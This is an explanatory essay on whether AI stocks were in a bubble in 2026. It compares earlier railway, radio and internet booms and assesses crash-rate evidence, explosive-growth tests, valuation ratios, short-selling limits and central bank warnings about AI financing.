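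| Radio, 1920s | In over four fifths of American homes by 1940 | No agreed way to make money from broadcasting | −97% for RCA, 1929 to 1932 |
| Internet, 1990s | Traffic doubling every year, against every 100 days | About $100 billion spent on American long-distance fibre, with heavy losses | −77% for the Nasdaq, 2000 to 2002 |

Investors in all four booms were right that the technology would become important. Those in the 1840s and 1990s misjudged how fast it would spread, by factors ranging from three for railway mileage to hundreds for three years of internet traffic. Railways' return on construction costs was less than half the forecast in the 1830s and less than a third of the forecast in the 1840s. For radio and the internet, the hardest part was picking the companies that would make money.

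These four booms don't show how well calibrated investors were. Investors didn't publish probabilities, and a price that turned out far too high may have been a fair bet on an unlikely success. Calculating how often such bets pay off would require many booms, and these four are not independent. The Railway Mania happened partly because the boom of the 1830s had ended well. The fibre networks and the internet companies failed in the same years and for overlapping reasons.

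The Railway Mania, radio and the internet all ended badly for people who bought near the top, but three cases are too few to show that most technology booms do, even if they hadn't been chosen for their crashes. If only half of all booms ended badly, three picked at random would still all do so one time in eight. Goldfarb and Kirsch's 88 technologies are a much better sample for estimating how often booms and busts occur. But their original 58 came from lists of innovations that had proved important, so those 58 can't show how often investors put money into a technology that never spread.

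## Whether prices can show that a boom is a bubble

Fama challenged anyone who talks about bubbles to find a systematic way of identifying them in advance. A list of famous crashes can't meet this challenge because it omits the booms that didn't end in a crash, so a fair test has to start from every steep rise in prices.

### Steep price rises

Greenwood and colleagues drew up a list of this kind, on which 21 of 40 American industries crashed within two years of their share prices doubling. Over those two years, the industries that crashed lost an average of 42% and the other 19 gained an average of 46%, so the average return across all 40 was close to zero. Health-care shares, for example, doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

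Crashes were more common after larger rises. The table gives the percentage of cases in which shares fell by at least 40% at some point in the next two years.

| Earlier two-year rise | American industries | Sectors in other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including falls | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Volatility alone doesn't seem to explain these crash rates. Industries that had doubled crashed much more often than equally volatile industries that hadn't. Volatility should also produce more large gains, but only 18% of the American industries that doubled went on to beat safe government bills by 40% or more over two years.

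A doubling is therefore a warning sign, although the evidence comes from few separate events. The 80% figure is based on 15 cases. Four of the 40 American run-ups were part of the dot-com boom, and several others were part of the boom that ended in 1929. The foreign data contain 107 run-ups in 31 countries, but the dot-com boom appears in ten of those countries.

Greenwood and colleagues also compared other features of the run-ups that investors can see. In those that ended in a crash, price gains tended to accelerate, and volatility tended to rise in the final year. More companies had issued shares, younger companies had gained more than older ones, and the whole stock market was more expensive relative to past earnings. Heavy trading, which many people associate with bubbles, was just as common in the run-ups that didn't crash. Fast sales growth also didn't distinguish the American run-ups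 that crashed from those that didn't.

With eleven features and only 40 cases, a few would look useful by chance. Six passed a correction designed to keep false discoveries to about one in ten. They helped investors who sold and stayed out for two years, but hardly helped those who stayed out for one. Even these results somewhat overstate the method's usefulness, because nobody in 1928 or 1999 knew which features would turn out to work.

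These crash rates are hard to apply to AI. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share price rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, but Nvidia is one company and the crash rates are for industries with at least ten. AI shares also span chips, software, cloud computing and electricity supply, just as dot-com shares were spread over several industries. Whether AI shares crashed in autumn 2026 depends on which shares are counted. Nvidia fell 47.5%, more than the 40% threshold, while the Nasdaq fell only about 17% between its October high and 20 November.

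### A test for explosive growth

The most widely used statistical test for bubbles, by the economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, checks whether a price's growth is speeding up, not how far the price has risen. Suppose a share's expected dividends make it worth $100, but it sells for $150. The extra $50 earns no dividends, so buyers will pay it only if they expect it to grow by as much as the return they require, say 8% a year. If the dividends behind the other $100 grow by 4% a year, the excess becomes a larger part of the price each year, and the price grows faster.

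The test looks for this acceleration with a regression:

Δ*y*ₜ = α + β*y*ₜ₋₁ + γ₁Δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *u*ₜ

Here *y* is usually the logarithm of the price, Δ*y* is its change since the previous period, and *u* is random noise. The γ terms allow for short-lived momentum. If β is zero, the level of the price has no effect on its next move, and the price wanders at random around a steady trend. If β is positive, the price rises faster the higher it gets. For example, if α is zero and β is 0.02, the price rises by about 2% on average in the next period when its logarithm is 1, and by about 4% when its logarithm is 2.

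A bubble may fill only a small part of the data, so researchers run the regression many times. For each date, they try every permitted starting point before it and keep the statistic that points most strongly to a positive β. They then compare this statistic with those from simulated series that wander randomly. They date the start of a bubble to when the statistic rises above a threshold, and the end to when it drops back below.

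*Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) applied the test to AI shares and found bubbles from December 2022 to January 2025 in the Nasdaq and in all of the Magnificent Seven except Apple. The same economists' *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026) still found exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia. Two other groups of researchers got different results.

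| Study | Prices tested | Nasdaq | Individual companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | January 2017 to January 2025 | Bubble from December 2022 | All of the Magnificent Seven except Apple |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* | Monthly, 1975 to 2025 | No bubble in 2020–2025 | After an adjustment for technology, signals for Tesla and Apple |
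| Sarkar and Wells | Daily, mostly 2022 to 2026 | No bubble in 2020–2026 | Alphabet, TSMC and Micron still in bubbles; Nvidia's over in 2024 |

Apple was the only company that Basele and colleagues cleared, but one of only two that Chen and colleagues singled out. Some of the differences between the two studies come from choices unrelated to AI. Chen and colleagues required each stretch of data to cover at least 50 months, so any stretch that ended by December 2025 had to begin by November 2021 and included the slump of 2022. That makes it hard to detect a boom that started at the end of 2022.

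Sarkar and Wells focused on volatility. The older tests assume that volatility is constant, so they can misclassify a turbulent period as an explosive one. An earlier version of the method indicated bubbles in eleven of their twelve companies for 2022 to 2026, which they considered implausible. Their own version indicated bubbles in six. About one in ten randomly wandering series would exceed its threshold, so chance alone should produce about one false alarm among twelve companies, or several at once if the companies' shares move together.

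The method's "collapse" date marks when a price stopped accelerating, and the price can still rise much further after that. Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 (one of their charts has January to August 2024). Yet the shares stood at $147 two months after the supposed collapse, and the company was worth $5.3 trillion by October 2026.

A more basic problem is that good news can produce the same price pattern as a bubble. Suppose a new technology will raise dividend growth for some years, until everyone has adopted it. As the best years approach, share prices climb faster and faster relative to current dividends. The ratio then falls back as those years pass. Chen and colleagues simulated such markets with correct prices throughout. The test should have raised false alarms in 5% of them, but it did so in 93% when applied to log prices with the trend removed,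 and in 100% when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

They tried to fix this by estimating how the Nasdaq had moved with three measures of technology (productivity, patents and investment in information technology) in calmer years. They then tested only the part of the price that those measures didn't explain. In the dot-com boom, they found an explosive period from December 1999 to March 2000, though the result is only weakly significant and disappears with some other choices of calm years. They found no explosive period from 2020 to 2025, when the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below the level that the three measures implied.

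That result supports AI share prices less than it seems to. With the other measures held constant, a 10% rise in technology investment went with a Nasdaq about 4% higher in the estimates for 1975 to 1990, and about 23% higher in those for 2006 to 2019. Companies have since spent heavily on data centres, and the second estimate treats this spending as a reason for high share prices. If overexcited investors paid for some of the data centres, the method would attribute part of a bubble to technology. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their result limits how much explosive growth is left unexplained but does not rule out speculation.

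### What valuation ratios predict

None of these tests directly checks whether companies earn enough to justify their prices. The best-known measure that does is the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, which divides share prices by average earnings over the previous ten years after adjusting for inflation. Averaging over ten years keeps a single recession or very good year from distorting the ratio. Edison Group's *AI's bubble watch* gave an American figure of 39.56 at one point in the AI boom, not far below the dot-com peak of 44.

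A high CAPE is nearly useless for predicting the next year's returns. Shiller first drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, and they doubled before they fell. The ratio has been much better at predicting returns over ten years. Shiller and the economist John Campbell found that high ratios tended to come before a decade of poor returns.

An example shows why the horizon matters. Suppose the ratio is 40 and earnings grow by 5% a year. If the ratio halves over ten years, share prices end up 19% lower, a loss of about 2% a year before dividends. If it stays at 40, prices rise by 63%. An investor who is confident that the ratio will eventually return to 20 can expect a poor decade, but knows very little about next year, because the ratio could easily rise to 45 before it falls to 20.

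The ten-year evidence is limited because Shiller's series starts in 1881 and so contains only about 14 separate decades. Low returns after high prices also don't prove that investors made a mistake, since they may have been willing to accept a lower return (the joint hypothesis problem again).

The CAPE is also a poor guide to fast-growing companies. If a company's profit has grown by 50% a year for ten years, its average profit over the decade is only 29% of its latest profit, so a price of 20 times the latest profit is 68 times the average. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* notes that, for AI shares, such measures don't fully account for the earnings growth investors expect.

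Nvidia looks cheap when measured against current profits instead. Based on its latest quarterly profit, annualized, the company was worth about 20 times earnings at the October peak and 11 times after the fall. Cisco traded at 222 times earnings in March 2000. Nvidia's low ratio is the best single number for the argument that there was no bubble.

However, the profits may not last. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) suggested that this time the bubble "may be in the earnings themselves". If customers are overspending on chips, a chip maker's profit is temporarily too high, and a share price set at a normal multiple of that profit is too high as well.

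Current profits are even harder to trust when suppliers invest in their own customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it on the chip maker's chips. If the chip maker keeps 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, as Nvidia did in its October quarter, its profit rises by $5.6 billion. If investors value the chip maker at 20 times its profit, its value rises by $112 billion. This is not a problem if the AI company goes on to earn enough to keep buying chips, but otherwise the chip maker has paid for its own sales. Fortune (2025) described one such arrangement, a $100 billion deal between Nvidia and OpenAI. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge.

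### How prices can rise and crash without a mistake

A share price can soar and then collapse even if investors use all the available information correctly. Part of Pástor and Veronesi's explanation is that uncertainty about how fast a company will grow makes its shares more valuable.

Uncertainty about growth can raise a share's price. For example, a share might pay $1 next year, with payments that then grow by either 2% or 6% a year forever, each equally likely. If investors discount the payments at 8%, dividing next year's payment by the discount rate minus growth gives a value of $16.67 in the slow case and $50 in the fast one, for an average of $33.33. If everybody knew that growth would be 4%, the average of the two rates, the share would be worth $25. Uncertainty therefore adds a third to the price, because fast growth adds much more value than slow growth takes away.

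Suppose investors now learn which growth rate is right. If it is 2%, the price halves from $33.33 to $16.67. The earlier price was right for the evidence at the time, but the fall would look like a burst bubble to anyone who saw only the price chart.

The second part of the explanation is risk. While few companies use a new technology, its failure would hardly affect the rest of the economy, and investors can protect themselves by holding many other shares. Once most companies depend on it, bad news about the technology affects the whole economy, and holding other shares gives less protection. Investors then demand a higher return for bearing the risk, so share prices fall.

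| Expected growth | Value at a discount rate of 8% | Value at a discount rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $16.67 | $12.50 |
| 4% | $25.00 | $16.67 |
| 6% | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| 2% or 6%, equal odds | $33.33 | $18.75 |
| 2% or 6%, with a 75% chance of 6% | $41.67 | $21.88 |

If the discount rate rises from 8% to 10%, the uncertain share loses 44% of its value, falling from $33.33 to $18.75. Even if good news about the technology raises the chance of fast growth from 50% to 75% at the same time, the price still drops by a third, to $21.88.

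This also helps explain why successful technologies so often seem to have had bubbles. A technology's risk spreads to the whole economy only if it does well enough for most companies to adopt it. People who later study important technologies are therefore looking at the cases in which early good news pushed prices up and wide adoption then pushed them down.

However, nearly all of the extra value from uncertainty comes from the distant future, which is a good reason for caution. If the payments in the example stopped after 20 years, uncertainty would add less than 2% to the price instead of 33%. Few investors can sensibly judge whether an AI company will still be growing by 6% a year in the 2060s.

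The theory can also justify almost any price if the amount of uncertainty can be chosen freely. With possible growth rates of 1% and 7%, the average is still 4%, but the share is worth $57. The explanation therefore needs a separate measure of how unsure investors were. Campbell and Turner's finding that the spread of risk explained little of the fall in railway share prices also counts against the theory.

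AI does seem to have gone through the change that Pástor and Veronesi describe. The Bank of England counted companies whose shares depend on AI, including some property and electricity companies, and found that they made up about 26% of the S&P 500 in late 2022 and 44% in October 2025. A setback for AI is now a setback for the whole index. But the theory can't easily account for Nvidia's fall, because AI's importance to the economy hardly changed in the six weeks that it took. (In the hedging model by Chen of the Federal Reserve, the spread of AI has the opposite effect, because people value AI shares more when they fear that AI will replace them.)

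### Why informed traders may not correct a price

Defenders of market efficiency often argue that if a price is too high, people who know this can sell the shares short, and that enough short selling would bring the price down to its proper level. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later, keeping the difference if the price has fallen by then.

Prices may rise much further before a crash. In the 21 American crashes on Greenwood and colleagues' list, share prices rose by another 30% on average after the industry's prices had doubled, and peaked about six months later. Somebody who sold $100 of shares short when the industry joined the list would typically have been $30 down at the peak, despite being right about the crash. In precious metals in the late 1970s, they would have been $107 down. German technology shares joined the equivalent list in March 1998 and peaked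 23 months later.

Most professional investors can't wait that long, because they manage other people's money and clients who see losses withdraw it. Investors who have sold borrowed shares must also give the lender more collateral as the price rises. Julian Robertson's fund company, Tiger Management, refused to buy technology shares in the late 1990s and lost many of its clients. In March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, it announced that it was closing.

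Investors can even profit from buying shares they know are overpriced. Suppose a share trades at $100 but is worth $60, and there is a 10% chance each month that the price will drop to $60. A buyer breaks even on average if the price rises by about 4.4% in the months without a crash (0.9 × $4.44 = 0.1 × $40). If it rises faster than that, short sellers lose money on average while buyers profit.

Hedge funds seem to have reasoned like this during the dot-com boom. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found that technology shares made up a larger proportion of the funds' holdings than of the market as a whole, so these sophisticated investors had helped to keep prices high. The funds gained from much of the rise, then avoided part of the fall by cutting their holdings of many individual shares before those shares collapsed.

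This evidence undermines the idea that prices must be right because experts are trading. It doesn't show that experts always know when prices are wrong, since a fund that thought technology shares were good value would also have bought them early on. The timing of the sales suggests skill, but some funds may have been lucky.

Investors could not sell some AI companies short. Until November 2026, a sceptic could bet against Anthropic only in small side markets such as perpetual futures, and the same was still true of OpenAI. The investors who set those companies' values in private funding rounds all wanted to buy.

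Borrowing by hedge funds can also make a fall in share prices worse. In July 2026 the Bank of England reported that investors' use of borrowed money in equity markets (leverage) had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Investors who buy with borrowed money may have to sell when prices drop, whatever they think the shares are worth. According to the Bank, some hedge funds cut their borrowing in the autumn, which amplified the moves in share prices. Part of the fall may therefore have been unrelated to investors' views of AI.

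### What central banks found in 2026

Central banks publish some of the most detailed assessments of AI finance, because they need to know how a fall in AI share prices would affect banks and other lenders. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque".

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The article also reports that their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. The commitments include leases, promises to buy computing power and guarantees for the separate companies that build the data centres. For comparison,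 Sarkar and Wells put the combined market value of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $10.7 trillion in March 2026.

Debt changes who loses money when expectations prove wrong. If shareholders pay the full $100 million for a data centre and its value falls to $60 million, they lose $40 million and nobody else is affected. If lenders provided $70 million of the $100 million, the shareholders lose their whole $30 million and the lenders lose $10 million. Lenders who have lost money may lend less to other businesses, so a mistake about AI could damage companies that never used it.

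Now Finance's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) reports that the Bank of England still thought valuations were high on some measures after the November falls, and that they depended heavily on whether technology companies make the profits investors expect from AI. The ECB also wrote that valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations". Neither statement means that prices were wrong. A central bank has to worry about a one-in-five chance of a crash, but an investor who sells because of that chance will usually regret it.

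The Bank's earlier warnings were of little use for timing. In December 2025 it was already calling American valuations the most stretched since the dot-com bubble, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025). An investor who sold a Nasdaq fund at the end of that month missed a rise of up to 18.7%, but the index had lost all of that gain and a little more by 20 November 2026. The investor was then about 2% better off than if they had kept the fund, plus any interest on their cash.

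### The case for a bubble and the case against

A strong argument that AI shares were in a bubble in October 2026 is that Nvidia's large profits came from other companies' heavy spending on data centres, which they increasingly funded with borrowed money and new shares. Anthropic had committed nearly $900 billion to computing, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If lenders or shareholders stopped providing the money, chip makers' profits would fall even if people kept using AI.

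A calculation based on Nvidia's accounts illustrates how far profits could fall. Suppose its revenue halved from $463 billion a year to about $230 billion, and competition reduced its profit from 56 cents of each dollar of revenue to 40. It would then earn about $93 billion a year, less than half of what even the November share price required at a discount rate of 10%.

Several of the usual warning signs were present too. Lamont's figures show that share issuance had risen. The market was also expensive relative to past earnings, and many professional investors who feared an AI bubble still held more technology shares than their benchmarks. Greenwood and colleagues' results suggest that a crash was considerably more likely than usual in such conditions.

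The case against a bubble is that AI companies' revenue is real and has repeatedly beaten forecasts. Anthropic took in well over three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. If growth continues at close to that rate, $900 billion of computing over several years looks much less reckless. Nvidia's revenue had also doubled in a year, and rents were rising even for old chips, which would be unlikely if companies had built more than customers wanted to use.

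Prices were also modest by the standards of 2000. Nvidia traded at 20 times its profits, so its price didn't depend on decades of growth as Cisco's had. Two of the three groups that tested the Nasdaq for explosive growth found none during the AI boom. The autumn fall in prices doesn't settle whether the boom was a bubble, because voters' hostility to data centres and the inquiry into Nvidia's accounts were new information, and prices may have been right before it emerged.

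Both sides can accept nearly all of these facts, but they disagree about how long customers will keep spending at this rate and how much of the money the suppliers will keep. A price test can't answer either question because it uses only past prices and earnings. There was good evidence before October that AI shares had an unusually high risk of crashing, but the evidence that they were too expensive on average is much weaker.

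### Overpriced shares and an underestimated technology

Share prices can be too high even if AI turns out to be far more useful than investors expected, though arguments about an AI bubble often turn into arguments about whether AI works. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, made part of this point in December 2025, when he said that AI's success would not guarantee the success of every highly valued company. In November 2026 he added that profits might arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

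Investors can overpay for a technology even when they underestimate its eventual profits, simply because those profits arrive later than expected. Suppose investors expect an AI company to earn $100 billion a year forever, starting next year. At a discount rate of 10%, they will pay $1,000 billion for it. The company ends up earning $200 billion a year, but the profits start ten years later than expected. At the same discount rate, those profits are worth only $771 billion today, so investors paid 30% too much.

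Debt makes this worse, because a company that financed its data centres with five-year bonds would have to repay them long before the first profits came in. It might go bankrupt, and whoever bought the data centres cheaply would collect the $200 billion a year.

The forecasting record suggests that something like this is possible for AI. Most forecasters expected AI milestones to come later than they did, so many investors probably underestimated the technology as well. Long-term interest rates in early 2026 also made it unlikely that investors were nearly certain of explosive growth. Someone could reasonably have thought in October 2026 that bond investors were underestimating AI and that Nvidia's shareholders were paying too much.
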